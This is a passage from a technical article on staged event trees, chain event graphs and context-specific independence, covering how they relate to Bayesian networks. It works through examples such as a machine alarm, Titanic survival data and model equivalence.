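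Shafer returned to the subject in a 2021 conference talk, *Event trees, situation spaces, chain event graphs, martingale spaces*. He calls each node of a tree a situation, and he also counts the results of merging nodes as situations. He comments that chain event graphs show only some of these situations. In the alarm example, "the machine is faulty" is a situation, but the graph has no single node for it. It has separate nodes for faulty machines with alarm A and faulty machines with alarm B, because their futures differ. A modeller who wants a single node for the fault needs a different rule for merging.

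### Reading independence from the graph

In a staged tree whose levels correspond to variables, one can read independence from the colours. According to *Bayesian Causal Effect Estimation for Categorical Data using Staged Tree Models* (2025), a variable $X_i$ is independent of an earlier variable $X_j$, given other earlier variables $X_K$, if and only if changing $X_j$ while holding $X_K$ fixed never changes the stage at which the tree determines $X_i$. In the alarm tree, the machine's state is independent of the alarm model because both state nodes are blue. The test result still depends on the alarm model given the machine's state, because the nodes for faulty machines have different colours.

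A cut in a chain event graph is a set of stages such that every path from the root to the sink passes through exactly one node belonging to them. Once we know which of these stages a path has reached, knowing how it got there doesn't help us predict the next event. A fine cut is defined the same way, but with positions instead of stages. Once we know the position, knowing how the path got there doesn't help us predict any of the future.

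The blue stage in the alarm graph is a cut by itself. Every machine reaches it, so knowing that a machine has reached it adds no information, and the machine's state is unconditionally independent of the alarm model. The positions $w_1$ and $w_2$ form a fine cut, but this gives no useful independence because knowing the position is equivalent to knowing the model.

The medical example has a more informative cut made up of two stages, one at which people with the symptom may develop the condition and one for people who never showed the symptom. Knowing whether somebody showed the symptom is therefore enough to predict the next event, and knowing their gender or the timing doesn't improve the prediction. Predicting both the condition and early death requires the fine cut, which separates women with late symptoms from everyone else who had the symptom.

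Cuts can also reveal variables that nobody thought to include. In another of Smith and Anderson's examples, an explorer may be bitten by a snake and may have an antidote, which works perfectly if she uses it. The obvious variables are whether she is bitten, whether she has the antidote and whether she dies tomorrow, and a Bayesian network on these three may have no missing arrows. In the tree, "not bitten" and "bitten but has the antidote" have the same future, so they merge. The resulting fine cut has two positions, which amount to a new variable, whether the explorer is in danger from a bite. Given this variable, her chance of dying does not depend on whether she avoided the snake or used the antidote.

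In the easiest case, every path crosses the same node, and whatever happens before that node is independent of whatever happens from it onwards. Every node in the graph for independent coin tosses is like this. Thwaites and Smith prove a partial converse for chain event graphs without colours. If what happens at one position is independent of what happens at a later one for every choice of positive branch probabilities, then either the later position is such a node or one lies between them.

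They leave out the colours because nodes in the same stage often stop having the same probabilities after new evidence. For example, if an alarm goes off, the probability of a fault rises from 0.2 to 0.18/0.26 ≈ 0.69 for a machine with model A, and to 0.14/0.22 ≈ 0.64 for one with model B. The nodes $v_1$ and $v_2$ had the same probabilities before the alarm but no longer do. In a Bayesian network, this is the effect of observing a collider.

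A single chain event graph may not show every independence in a problem, because its cuts always separate earlier events from later ones. Smith and Anderson note that the analyst sometimes has to redraw the tree with its variables in a different order and build a second graph.

### Stages and coincidences

Two nodes can have equal probabilities by coincidence. In Shachter's contest, a win has probability 1/2 whichever way the first coin lands. But if the second coin landed heads 70% of the time, the probability of a win would be 0.7 if the first coin landed heads and 0.3 if it landed tails. Putting the two nodes in one stage would encode an independence that holds only while the second coin is fair.

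The test in the original machine problem, a less obvious case, gives the correct result with probability 0.9 whether the machine is faulty or sound. Labelling the branches "correct" and "wrong" instead of "alarm" and "silent" therefore gives the two nodes identical probabilities. Smith and Anderson's definition of a stage allows such relabelling, which is sometimes useful. For example, the chance that a patient's test result changes between two visits may not depend on the first result.

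Whether the two test nodes belong in one stage can't be judged from their probabilities alone, because it depends on how the test works. Suppose first that the sensor is perfect but sends its result down a noisy line that reverses one message in ten, so the test is correct with probability 0.9 at both nodes. If the line gets worse and reverses one in five, both probabilities change to 0.8 and still match. Now suppose that the test is an alarm that goes off when the machine's vibration exceeds a threshold, and that it is also correct with probability 0.9 at both nodes. If the threshold is lowered, the alarm might catch 95% of faults but also go off on 20% of sound machines, which would make the test correct with probability 0.95 at one node and 0.8 at the other.

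A stage is therefore a claim about the process, so it should still hold if the probabilities change. Accordingly, *Staged Event Trees for Transparent Treatment Effect Estimation* (2025) defines a staged tree model as the set of all joint distributions that give equal probabilities to nodes in the same stage. Görgen, Leonelli and Marigliano (2020), in *The curved exponential family of a staged tree*, describe each stage as a set of nodes that share their parameters. The alarm tree has seven two-way chance nodes and would normally need seven probabilities, but because it has five stages, it needs only five. One can also draw a chain event graph before knowing any of these probabilities, as Smith and Anderson point out, because an expert can judge that two probabilities are equal without knowing their values.

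An example for the software package *stCEG* illustrates this with data on homicides in London. Killings with a blunt implement and killings with a knife are in the same stage for the victim's sex, with an initial estimate that 27% of victims are female in both cases. Adding data on 154 killings raises both estimates to 37%. The two kinds of killing remain in the same stage, so data on each contribute to the estimate for the other. If the two estimates had been equal only by coincidence, this pooling would have biased both.

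Strong and Smith (2022), in *Scalable Model Selection for Staged Trees*, have the modeller declare which nodes could plausibly share a stage, such as nodes that stand for the same variable. An algorithm then searches for stages only within those groups. This stops it from merging unrelated nodes, such as a coin toss and a disease, just because both happen to have probability 0.5, but the data can still mislead it. The standard method starts with every node in its own stage and repeatedly makes the merge that most improves the fit. A stage with a lot of data can then absorb nodes with very little, even if their probabilities look quite different.

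Strong and Smith's method orders the nodes by estimated probability and merges only those adjacent in that order. On one dataset of simulated chest-clinic patients, it took under five seconds and found a better-fitting model than the standard method, which took about 50 minutes. But it automatically puts nodes with identical estimates in the same stage. Two nodes with no data and the same starting assumptions will therefore share a stage, which the modeller should treat as a guess.

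### Three relations between nodes

The table compares stages and positions with information sets.

| Relation | What must match | Example without the other two |
|---|---|---|
| Same information set | The agent's knowledge and its options | After an alarm, the run-or-repair nodes for a faulty and a sound machine |
| Same stage | Labels and probabilities of the next branches | The state nodes for alarm models A and B |
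| Same position | Labels and probabilities (and any payoffs) all the way to the leaves | Impossible, since it implies the same stage; the two green alarm nodes share a stage and a position but no information set |

In the first example, however, the branch probabilities at run-or-repair nodes come from the agent's policy. Any policy assigns the same probabilities to every node in an information set, so the set acts like a stage once the agent has a policy. Nodes in different information sets can also have equal probabilities, for instance if the agent always repairs the machine, but this is a coincidence and need not hold under another policy.

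Chain event graphs can include decision nodes, and two such nodes can be said to share a position if they offer the same options with the same consequences. The two run-or-repair nodes for a tested faulty machine then share a position, but they are in different information sets, so merging them would force the agent to ignore the alarm. If two decision nodes differed only in the colour of the machine's casing, which the agent can't see and which affects nothing, they would share both a position and an information set, and merging them would do no harm.

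None of the three relations is equivalent to standing for the same variable, which is the relation the programmer with the two coins was looking for. All four alarm nodes in the staged tree stand for the test result, but they belong to three stages and three positions.

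## Context-specific independence

A Bayesian network for the firm with two alarm models has three variables, with arrows from Model and Machine into Result. The arrow from Model is needed because model A detects more faults than model B. On sound machines, however, the alarm goes off with probability 0.1 for either model, and the graph cannot show this. The staged tree shows it by giving two nodes the same colour.

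An independence that holds only when some other variable has a particular value is called context-specific. Boutilier, Friedman and colleagues (1996), in *Context-Specific Independence in Bayesian Networks*, define it as follows. Let $X$, $Y$, $Z$ and $C$ be sets of variables with no members in common, and let the context $c$ be one assignment of values to $C$. Then $X$ and $Y$ are independent given $Z$ in the context $c$ if

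$$\Pr(X \mid Y, Z, c) = \Pr(X \mid Z, c) \quad \text{whenever } \Pr(Y, Z, c) > 0.$$

Ordinary conditional independence given $Z$ and $C$ requires this equation to hold for every value of $C$. In the alarm example, $c$ is "the machine is sound" and $Z$ is empty.

Context-specific independence first appeared in work on influence diagrams, according to Poole and Zhang's *Exploiting Contextual Independence in Probabilistic Inference* (2003). Boutilier and colleagues remark that these diagrams usually contain a lot of it, because actions often have an effect only in certain circumstances. In the original machine problem, for example, repairing gives the same payoff whether the machine is faulty or sound, so Payoff is independent of Machine given Test in the context "repair".

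This would be false without "given Test". Suppose the agent tests half of its machines, repairs all the untested ones, and repairs a tested one only after an alarm. If the agent repaired a machine and got 3, it skipped the test, and the machine was faulty with probability 0.2. If it got 2, it ran the test and there was an alarm, so the probability is 0.69. Repairing makes the machine's state irrelevant to the payoff, but the payoff is still evidence about the state until one knows whether the agent ran the test.

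### Trees in place of tables

The full table for Payoff has eight rows, one for each combination of Machine, Test and Act. A small tree that asks about Act first, then Test, and about Machine only if the agent runs it, has six leaves:

| Act | Test | Machine | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run | No | Faulty | −20 |
| Run | No | Sound | 10 |
| Run | Yes | Faulty | −21 |
| Run | Yes | Sound | 9 |
| Repair | No | Either | 3 |
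| Repair | Yes | Either | 2 |

This tree describes only how one variable depends on its parents, so it is much smaller than an event tree for the whole problem. The saving over a table can be larger when the variable has more parents. Boutilier and colleagues consider a variable with five two-valued parents, one of which acts as a selector. If the selector is true, the variable depends on two of the other four parents, and if it is false, on the remaining two. The tree has eight leaves, compared with 32 rows in the table.

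The order in which a tree splits on variables matters. A tree for Payoff that starts with Machine needs all eight leaves, because it has already split the repair cases before it splits on Act. Sometimes no order shows every independence. Suppose a siren sounds with probability 0.95 if it has power and a working sensor, and never otherwise. A tree that splits on power first shows that the sensor doesn't matter without power, but not that power doesn't matter when the sensor is broken. Splitting on the sensor first shows only the second of these. Boutilier and colleagues accept that reading independences off a tree can miss true ones, though it never gives a false one.

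### Labels on arrows

Pensar, Nyman and colleagues (2013), in *Labeled Directed Acyclic Graphs*, put the information on the network's arrows instead. The label on an arrow from $Y$ to $X$ lists the combinations of values of $X$'s other parents for which $Y$ makes no difference to $X$. In the siren example, the arrow from the sensor is labeled "no power" and the arrow from the power supply is labeled "broken sensor", so the graph shows both independences.

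In an example borrowed from earlier work, a guard watches workers, visitors and spies approach a building. The guard can see each person's gender and whether they wear a badge. Spies always wear badges and visitors never do, while female workers wear them more often than male workers. An ordinary network needs an arrow from gender to badge and 11 probabilities. Labeling that arrow "spy, visitor", to show that gender makes no difference for those two groups, reduces the number of probabilities to nine.

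Labels can imply other labels. Suppose the sensor makes no difference to the siren even when the power is on. All four rows of the siren's table must then be equal, so the power supply makes no difference either, although the label on its arrow still lists only the case where the sensor is broken. Pensar and colleagues therefore ask modellers to write out every implied label and to delete any arrow whose label covers all cases.

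### How a context cuts an arrow

Boutilier and colleagues call an arrow vacuous in a context if the variable it starts from makes no difference to the variable it points to in that context. To check for independence in a context, one deletes the vacuous arrows and applies d-separation to the remaining graph, treating the context variables as observed.

In the machine diagram, the path Machine → Result → Act connects the machine's state to the agent's action, and observing Test doesn't block it. But if the agent skips the test, Result is "no result" whatever the machine's state, so the arrow from Machine to Result has no effect. Deleting that arrow separates Machine from Act. An agent that skips the test therefore can't match its action to the machine's state under any policy, which the graph alone does not show.

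The deletions also save computation. Cutset conditioning, a standard method, fixes the values of a few variables to break the network's loops, solves the simpler network, and repeats this for every combination of values. With three binary variables, this takes eight runs. If two of them matter only when the third is false, five runs are enough.

Boutilier and colleagues state that their test finds every independence that the arrows and the local statements guarantee. Pensar and colleagues give examples where it does so only if one also checks each context separately. For example, a recorder might have a switch that somebody sets without looking at the sensor. In one position, the recorder stores the sensor's reading but does not affect the siren. In the other, the recorder controls the siren but the sensor does not affect the recorder. The path Sensor → Recorder → Siren looks open in the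 graph alone, but each switch position removes one of its two arrows. The siren is therefore independent of the sensor in both contexts. Because the switch position is also independent of the sensor, the siren is independent of the sensor overall.

*First-Order Context-Specific Likelihood Weighting in Hybrid Probabilistic Logic Programs* (2022) reports that one can check an ordinary independence in time proportional to the size of the graph, whereas checking an arbitrary context-specific one is coNP-hard. No polynomial-time method can therefore check context-specific independence in general unless P = NP.

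Two recent papers refine the cutting step. *On the Granularity of Causal Effect Identifiability* (2025) constructs graphs for a context that preserve equalities between probabilities as well as independences, though a problem may have several such graphs. *A mechanistic characterization of missingness at random* (2026) allows contexts whose variables are not parents of the affected variable, since these can still cut an arrow by limiting which values the parents can take. But if three two-valued parents always agree in some context, any one of them determines the other two, so one can delete any two of their arrows but not all three.

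### Partial and local independence

Suppose the firm starts fitting a third alarm, model C, which goes off on 30% of sound machines. For a sound machine, the result now depends on the model, but it still makes no difference whether the model is A or B. This is a partial independence, which covers only some of a variable's values. The variable needs at least three values, because an independence between two values would cover the whole of a two-valued variable.

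Local independence is looser still and requires only that two rows of a table be equal. In Shachter's contest, where the contestant wins if two coins match, the chance of winning is the same after two heads as after two tails. The two rows differ in both coins, and whichever way one coin lands, the other still matters. Leonelli and Varando (2022), in *Structural Learning of Simple Staged Trees*, use a tree with this pattern to show that some staged trees have no equivalent Bayesian network on the same variables. (In the contest, one could add a variable for whether the coins match.)

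Varando, Carli and Leonelli (2022), in *Staged Trees and Asymmetry-Labeled DAGs*, define all three kinds by an equation between probabilities:

| Kind | Equation | Where it must hold |
|---|---|---|
| Context-specific | $\Pr(x \mid y, c) = \Pr(x \mid y', c)$ | For all values $y, y'$ of $Y$, in the context $c$ |
| Partial | $\Pr(x \mid y, c) = \Pr(x \mid y', c)$ | For $y, y'$ in a chosen subset of $Y$'s values, in the context $c$ |
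| Local | $\Pr(x \mid a) = \Pr(x \mid a')$ | For two assignments $a, a'$ to the earlier variables |

A staged tree can express context-specific, partial and local independence because a stage can contain any set of nodes for the same variable, but someone has to work out what each stage means. *Bayesian Causal Effect Estimation for Categorical Data using Staged Tree Models* puts little emphasis on partial and local independence because they are harder to interpret in complex models.

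Varando and colleagues summarise a staged tree by drawing a network and colouring each arrow by its type of dependence. Four colours mark dependence that is total, as in an ordinary network, or that has context-specific, partial or local exceptions. A fifth marks arrows with both context-specific and partial exceptions. Unlike Pensar and colleagues' labels, the colours don't show which contexts are involved, so the reader has to look those up in the tree. Leaving the contexts out keeps the drawing legible for large problems. For a survey of Italian firms, the full tree would have had more than 100,000 leaves, but the network had 35 arrows, only five of which showed total dependence.

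### The Titanic data

Varando and colleagues' main example uses a dataset on the people aboard the Titanic, with four variables: class (first, second, third or crew), gender, survival, and age (child or adult). An ordinary network learned from the data has one independence, between age and gender given class and survival. The staged tree learned from the same data has none that hold in every context, but it has all three of the weaker kinds:

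- Context-specific: among the crew, age is independent of gender and survival. (Every crew member in the data is an adult.)
- Partial: the proportion of men is the same in first and second class, but not in third class or among the crew.
- Local: female passengers in third class have the same chance of survival as male passengers in first class.

The last of these is a modelling choice, since the raw survival rates were about 46% and 34%. The search merged the two groups because, with fewer than 200 people in each, the gap was too small to justify another parameter.

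The authors compare the models by their Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which rewards a close fit and penalises extra parameters, so a lower score is better. The staged tree scores 10440.39 and the network 10502.28. The tree has 16 free probabilities and the network 23, even though a network that allowed for all the tree's dependences would have every possible arrow. Friedman and Goldszmidt (1996), in *Learning Bayesian Networks with Local Structure*, had also found that networks learned with structured tables tended to have more arrows but need fewer parameters.

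In a further comparison, the staged trees also scored better than the networks on all nine datasets. The trees could not have scored worse, because each search started from the network and merged stages only when doing so improved the score. The size of the improvement is therefore more informative. It ranged from 15 points on a dataset of PhD students' articles to 644 on a dataset of nursery school applications.

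Much of the gain may come from exceptions that are hard to interpret. On the Titanic data, a search that could add only context-specific statements achieved a little over a third of the improvement (a score of 10,479). On a survey of 38,156 Italians about sport, friendship, trust and life satisfaction, the same restricted search achieved about four-fifths of the improvement (251,673, compared with 251,648 for the unrestricted tree and 251,781 for the network).

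### CStrees

Duarte and Solus (2021), in *Representation of Context-Specific Causal Models with Observational and Interventional Data*, restrict which nodes can form a stage. In their CStrees, each level of the tree corresponds to a variable, and a stage consists of all the nodes on a level that share fixed values of some earlier variables. The alarm tree is a CStree because its green stage contains every node with a sound machine and its blue stage contains every node on its level. The Titanic tree is not, because first and second class form a stage without the other two.

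The rule also excludes some trees whose independences are all context-specific. In the siren example, three of the four combinations of power and sensor have the same probability, but fixing the value of power, sensor, or both never selects exactly those three. A CStree must split them into two stages, so it cannot express one of the two statements that labels can.

Duarte and Solus prove that one can replace any CStree with a small collection of ordinary graphs, one for each context that matters. In their example, $X_1$ to $X_4$ each take the value 1 or 2. If $X_2 = 1$, then $X_3$ doesn't depend on $X_1$. And $X_4$ doesn't depend on $X_2$ unless $X_1$ and $X_3$ are both 2. The tree has 11 stages where an unrestricted one would have 15. A single network would need every possible arrow, but three graphs contain all the independences:

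| Context | Graph of the other variables | Independence |
|---|---|---|
| $X_1 = 1$ | $X_2 \to X_3 \to X_4$ | $X_4$ and $X_2$, given $X_3$ |
| $X_2 = 1$ | $X_1 \to X_4 \leftarrow X_3$ | $X_3$ and $X_1$ |
| $X_3 = 1$ | $X_2 \leftarrow X_1 \to X_4$ | $X_4$ and $X_2$, given $X_1$ |

D-separation applies to each of these graphs as usual. The graphs also provide a simple test of whether two CStrees describe the same set of distributions. The trees must have the same contexts, and in each context their graphs must have the same connections, ignoring direction, and the same colliders whose parents are not joined by an arrow. For staged trees in general, the known methods involve searching through sequences of transformations or using computer algebra.

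The restriction also leaves fewer models to search. For four binary variables, there are 543 network structures, 59,136 CStrees and 2,980,800 staged trees with one variable per level. For five, there are 29,281 networks, about 26 billion CStrees and about 1.6 × 10¹⁷ staged trees, so even CStrees soon become too many to try one by one. In tests on simulated and real data, Duarte and Solus found no significant loss of predictive accuracy from using CStrees instead of general staged trees.

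### Hidden contexts and causal effects

The methods so far assume that the context is recorded. *Context-Specific Causal Graph Discovery with Unobserved Contexts* (2025) deals with data in which a link between two variables appears and disappears, for example over time, and no recorded variable shows when. Its method outputs a set of independence structures, since no single one fits all the data. *Partially Observed Structural Causal Models* (2026) extends labelled graphs to contexts that are hidden or measured with noise, and to arrows that are present only with some probability.

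Context-specific independence can also make it possible to calculate the effect of an action when the graph alone does not. Suppose two clinics give the same drug to similar patients. One assigns the drug at random, while doctors at the other choose who gets it based on an unrecorded judgement of the patient's health. The graph needs an arrow from health to treatment because of the second clinic, and with this arrow the drug's effect cannot be calculated from the graph alone. If a label marks the arrow as vacuous at the first clinic, the effect can be calculated from that clinic's records. Tikka, Hyttinen and Karvanen (2019), in *Identifying Causal Effects via Context-specific Independence Relations*, show that methods based on the do-calculus, the standard rules for deriving causal effects from a graph, are incomplete when such independences exist. They provide a calculus and a search procedure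 that account for these independences. *Causal inference amid missingness-specific independencies and mechanism shifts* (2025) applies labelled graphs to data with missing values, where an independence may hold only among cases in which a particular variable was recorded.

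## When a tree with merged nodes is a Bayesian network

Staged trees can express independences that a Bayesian network cannot, so converting a tree into a network may lose some of the information in the tree's colours, while converting a network into a tree loses none. For trees with only chance nodes, an exact rule determines which ones a network can replace.

### From a network to a staged tree

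A Bayesian network converts to a full event tree with one level per variable, ordered so that each variable comes after its parents, and one branch per value. Two nodes on the same level get the same colour if and only if the parents of that level's variable have the same values at both nodes.

In a network for ten independent coin flips, no flip has any parents, so each level of the tree gets a single colour and the 1,023 coin nodes have ten colours in total. If the probabilities for the second flip change when the first lands tails, the first flip becomes a parent of the second, and the two nodes for the second flip get different colours.

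Smith and Anderson describe a network in much the same way, as a list of equations. Each equation sets a variable's probabilities equal at two nodes where the variable's parents have the same values. The colours impose the same equations, so the tree and the network allow exactly the same set of joint distributions, which statisticians call a model.

In the network for the firm's two alarm models, Model and Machine are the parents of Result, so the tree built from it has one colour for the two machine-state nodes and a different colour for each of the four result nodes. The firm's original staged tree had only three colours for the result nodes because the two models have equal false-alarm rates. The network does not record that equality, so converting it back into a tree cannot restore the shared colour.

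### From a staged tree to a network

Varando and colleagues give a rule for the opposite direction. Suppose a tree has one level for each of the variables $X_1, \dots, X_p$, and write $\kappa(x)$ for the colour of the node reached by the values $x$. Draw an arrow from $X_k$ to a later variable $X_i$ if and only if there are two nodes $x$ and $x'$ at which $X_i$ branches such that

$$x_j = x'_j \ \text{ for all } j \neq k, \quad \text{and} \quad \kappa(x) \neq \kappa(x').$$

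In other words, $X_k$ is a parent of $X_i$ if changing $X_k$ alone can change the colour.

In the firm's alarm tree, changing the alarm model never changes the colour of a machine-state node, so there is no arrow from Model to Machine. If the machine is faulty, changing the model changes the result node from red to orange. This is enough for an arrow from Model to Result, even though the model makes no difference if the machine is sound. Changing the machine from faulty to sound also changes the result node's colour, so Machine is the other parent of Result.

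The resulting network allows every distribution that the tree allows. If two nodes on the same level have different colours, we can turn one into the other by changing the variables on which they differ, one at a time. The colour must change at some step, and the variable changed at that step is a parent, so the two nodes differ in the value of at least one parent. Nodes on the same level with the same parent values therefore have the same colour, which is all that the network requires.

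The network is also the smallest one that does this for the given order. The rule draws an arrow from $X_k$ to $X_i$ only when two nodes that differ only in $X_k$ have different colours. In a network with the same order but without that arrow, those two nodes would agree on all of $X_i$'s parents, so they would need the same colour. That network therefore could not allow all of the tree's distributions.

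The tree and the network represent the same model if, in addition, nodes with the same colour always agree on the values of the parents. Otherwise, the network allows some distributions that the tree rules out.

Every independence that d-separation gives in the network holds throughout the tree's model, but d-separation can miss others that hold there. Varando and colleagues claim that the two sets of independences are the same, but the recorder from the previous section is a counterexample. If the order is switch, sensor, recorder, siren, the rule draws both Sensor → Recorder and Recorder → Siren, because each effect exists in one position of the switch. The path from the sensor to the siren is then open, but the two are independent because no position has both effects.

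### Three colourings of the same tree

Let $X_1$, $X_2$ and $X_3$ each take the value 0 or 1. The root and the two nodes for $X_2$ all have different colours, so the network always has an arrow from $X_1$ to $X_2$. The four nodes for $X_3$ are 00, 01, 10 and 11, named after the values of $X_1$ and $X_2$. Here are three ways to colour them:

| Colour classes for $X_3$ | Parents of $X_3$ | Free parameters in the tree | Free parameters in the network |
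|---|---|---|---|
| {00, 01}, {10, 11} | $X_1$ | 5 | 5 |
| {00, 01}, {10}, {11} | $X_1$, $X_2$ | 6 | 7 |
| {00, 11}, {01, 10} | $X_1$, $X_2$ | 5 | 7 |

A stage with $m$ branches has $m - 1$ free parameters, because its probabilities sum to one. Each colour here adds one parameter, and the first two levels have three in total.

With the first colouring, changing $X_2$ never changes the colour, so $X_1$ is the only parent of $X_3$. Its table in the network has two rows, one for each colour, and the translation loses no information.

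With the second colouring, changing $X_2$ doesn't affect the distribution of $X_3$ when $X_1 = 0$ but does when $X_1 = 1$, so $X_2$ becomes a parent of $X_3$. The network's table for $X_3$ now has four rows and no longer records that $X_3$ is independent of $X_2$ when $X_1 = 0$.

The third colouring follows the pattern of Shachter's contest, which is won if two coins match. Changing either variable always changes the colour, so both are parents. The tree has no more parameters than with the first colouring, but the network has seven, which is enough to describe any distribution over the eight outcomes.

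Suppose that under the third colouring, $X_3 = 1$ has probability 0.9 if the first two variables match and 0.2 if they don't. The network's table for $X_3$ can contain exactly these probabilities, with 0.9 in two rows and 0.2 in the other two. But the network doesn't require the rows within each pair to be equal, so changing only the row for 11 to 0.5 would give a table that is valid for the network but not for the tree. Losing this requirement is harmless if one knows all the probabilities and only wants to calculate with them, but it matters if one has to estimate them from data or may revise them later.

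An extra variable can sometimes recover the loss. Under the third colouring, as in the contest, a variable for whether $X_1$ and $X_2$ match could be the only parent of $X_3$. The modeller would have to fix the new variable's table in advance, because otherwise it would add free parameters.

### The general condition

Duarte and Solus (2021), in *A New Characterization of Discrete Decomposable Graphical Models*, state which staged trees come from Bayesian networks. For each level of the tree, there must be a set of earlier variables such that two nodes on that level have the same colour exactly when those variables have the same values at both nodes. These variables are the parents of the variable that branches at that level. If it has no parents, all the nodes on the level have the same colour, and if every earlier variable is a parent, they all have different colours.

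The first colouring meets this condition with the set $\{X_1\}$. The second does not, because $X_1$ alone fixes the class {00, 01}, but the other two classes also depend on $X_2$. In a CStree, the set can vary in this way between stages on the same level, but in a network it cannot. No set gives the third colouring.

So all the colour classes on a level must be the same size, and if every variable has two values, the number of classes must be a power of two. The second colouring fails both checks. The third passes both but still isn't a network's tree, so the checks can only rule a network out.

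The condition determines whether a tree has the same model as a network whose arrows follow the tree's order. Duarte and Solus consider it likely, but do not prove, that a tree that fails the condition also matches no network with a different order.

Even in a network's tree, nodes in the same stage may have different futures, and such nodes stay separate in a chain event graph. Duarte and Solus's main theorem implies that if all nodes in the same stage also share a position, any two parents of the same variable must have an arrow between them. The alarm network has no arrow between Model and Machine, which are both parents of Result, so its tree must contain nodes that share a stage but cannot merge. If Model comes first, these are the machine-state nodes.

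### What the test assumes

The test applies only if every path has the same variables in the same order, with the same possible values. The machine problem's original tree would fail this requirement even if the decisions were chance events, because only the paths with a test have an alarm node.

Impossible combinations of values can make the choice of parents ambiguous. Suppose $X_2$ is always equal to $X_1$, so that 01 and 10 never occur, and $X_3 = 1$ is more likely at 11 than at 00. The colours of the two impossible nodes are then arbitrary. If 01 has the same colour as 00, and 10 the same as 11, the rule makes $X_1$ the only parent of $X_3$. If 01 has the same colour as 11, and 10 the same as 00, $X_2$ is the only parent. Both networks fit the distribution and have the same number of arrows. This cannot happen if every combination of values has positive probability, because each variable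 then has a unique smallest set of parents for a given order, according to *Efficient Bayesian network structure learning via local Markov boundary search* (2021).

### Changing the order of the variables

The firm's alarm tree has seven nodes and five colours when the order is Model, Machine, Result. Now put Result first, followed by Model and Machine. The distribution over the eight outcomes is the same, but Bayes' theorem gives new branch probabilities:

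| Node | Next variable | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Root | Result | Alarm 0.24 |
| Alarm | Model | A 0.54 |
| Silent | Model | A 0.49 |
| Alarm, A | Machine | Faulty 0.69 |
| Alarm, B | Machine | Faulty 0.64 |
| Silent, A | Machine | Faulty 0.03 |
| Silent, B | Machine | Faulty 0.08 |

No two nodes for the same variable now have equal probabilities, so none share a colour. The tree has seven free parameters instead of five, and its network has all three possible arrows instead of two. The machine's state is still independent of the alarm model, and the two models still have equal false-alarm rates, but expressing either fact now takes an equation involving several levels of the tree, which colours cannot express.

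A bad order adds more arrows as the number of causes grows. Suppose four independent variables affect one outcome. The network has four arrows if the causes come first, but it will generally have all ten possible arrows if the outcome comes first, because knowing the outcome makes the causes dependent on one another. *Automated Construction of Sparse Bayesian Networks from Unstructured Probabilistic Models* (2013) gives a similar example, in which the smallest network for one order is fully connected and so shows no independence.

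Sometimes no single variable order gives a network that shows every independence. In the recorder example, swapping the last two variables gives the order switch, sensor, siren, recorder. The recorder is then a collider between the sensor and the siren, so the network shows the independence that the earlier one did not. But it no longer shows that the sensor and the siren are also independent given both the switch and the recorder. *Causal Networks* (2013) proves that every independence appears in the smallest network for at least one order.

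With real data, people sometimes treat the order that gives the simplest tree as evidence about what causes what. *Context-Specific Causal Discovery for Categorical Data Using Staged Trees* (Leonelli and Varando, 2021) studies how El Niño affects spring rainfall in Australia, partly through a temperature pattern called the Indian Ocean Dipole. El Niño and the Dipole each have three phases in the data. When El Niño comes first in the tree, the search gives the Dipole the same distribution in neutral and La Niña years, so those two Dipole nodes share a colour. When the Dipole comes first, no two El Niño nodes share a colour.

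They compare the two trees by the Akaike information criterion, which penalises extra parameters. Lower scores are better. The tree with El Niño first scores 368.23 and the other 371.04, which they take to favour putting El Niño first. This evidence is weak because the shared colour saves two parameters, which can improve the score by at most four points, and the gap is 2.8. The inference also assumes that the simpler model is the true one.

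A search for the best variable order doesn't have to build a tree for every order. In the searches that Leonelli and Varando use, the colouring of a variable's nodes depends on which variables come before it but not on their order. With ten variables, the search can therefore solve 5,120 colouring problems (512 possible sets of predecessors for each variable) and combine the results, instead of building 3,628,800 trees, one for each order.

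### Different trees with the same model

One can compare the connections and colliders of two networks to tell whether they have the same model, as with the graphs of CStrees. Trees are harder to compare because trees of different shapes can have the same model. Görgen and colleagues prove that if no two nodes share a stage, any two trees with the same number of leaves have the same model, namely every positive distribution over the leaves. The shape of such a tree therefore imposes no independence. *Graphical Models Induced by Irreversible Event Accumulation on Trees* (2026) makes the same point about event trees in general, but in the special setting it studies, the shape does determine independence.

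Görgen and Smith (2015), in *Equivalence Classes of Staged Trees*, show that two operations connect all the trees with a given model:

- A swap reverses two consecutive steps. It requires all the nodes directly below the first step to share a stage, which makes the second step independent of the first.
- A resize replaces several consecutive steps with one step that has a branch for each path through them, or does the reverse.

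In the alarm tree, the two machine-state nodes share a stage, so a swap can put Machine before Model. In a tree with no shared stages, resizing can turn the whole tree into a root with one branch per leaf. Resizing other trees might destroy an equality that the colours record. *Score Equivalence for Staged Trees* (2022) reports two cases from the literature in which resizing produces a staged tree. In the first, the part being resized has no shared stages. In the second, the resize covers several matching parts together, and their nodes share no stage with any node outside those parts.

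Görgen and Smith prove that two staged trees have the same model if and only if some finite sequence of swaps and resizes turns one into the other. They assume that all probabilities are positive and that no path meets the same stage twice. The second assumption excludes, for example, a tree for repeated tosses of one coin, where every node is in the same stage.

One example involves a child's social background, the family's economic situation and the number of stressful life events. Given social background, the number of life events is independent of economic situation, so the corresponding network has arrows from social background to the other two variables. Swapping economic situation and life events everywhere in the tree gives another tree with one variable per level. Swapping them only for children from a low social background puts the variables in different orders on different branches,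 so the test for a network no longer applies, but the model is unchanged. A tree that does not meet the test's assumptions may therefore still represent the same model as a network, and swapping variables may reveal this.

Swaps on separate branches make these classes very large. According to *Discovery of statistical equivalence classes using computer algebra* (2017), four independent variables with three values each have 55,296 equivalent staged trees. Any of the four variables can come first, and the other three can be arranged in 24 ways below each of its three branches, so the total is 4 × 24³. Only 24 of these trees have the same order on every path. The corresponding network is a single graph with four nodes and no arrows.

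Leonelli and Varando offer a partial test that avoids listing the whole class. It starts with the tree's smallest network and fixes the direction of every arrow whose dependence has context-specific, partial or local exceptions. One may reverse the other arrows if this changes neither the model of the whole network nor the model of those other arrows taken alone. Any order of the variables that fits the new arrows then has a staged tree with the same model as the original tree.

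They apply the test to a survey of 35,870 Italians. For the first three variables in their tree, playing sport is independent of satisfaction with the local environment, given whether the person has friends to count on. Four of the six orders of these variables are equivalent. The other two put the friends variable last, which would make it a collider.

Leonelli and Varando also state the converse, that trees with the same model always have smallest networks with the same model. The recorder example contradicts this. Suppose all four variables have two values and every device makes occasional errors, so that no probability is zero. The trees for the two orders then have the same model, with eight free parameters each, but their smallest networks have different models because the recorder is a collider between the sensor and the siren in only one of them. Passing the test therefore shows that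 two trees are equivalent, but trees that fail it may still be equivalent.

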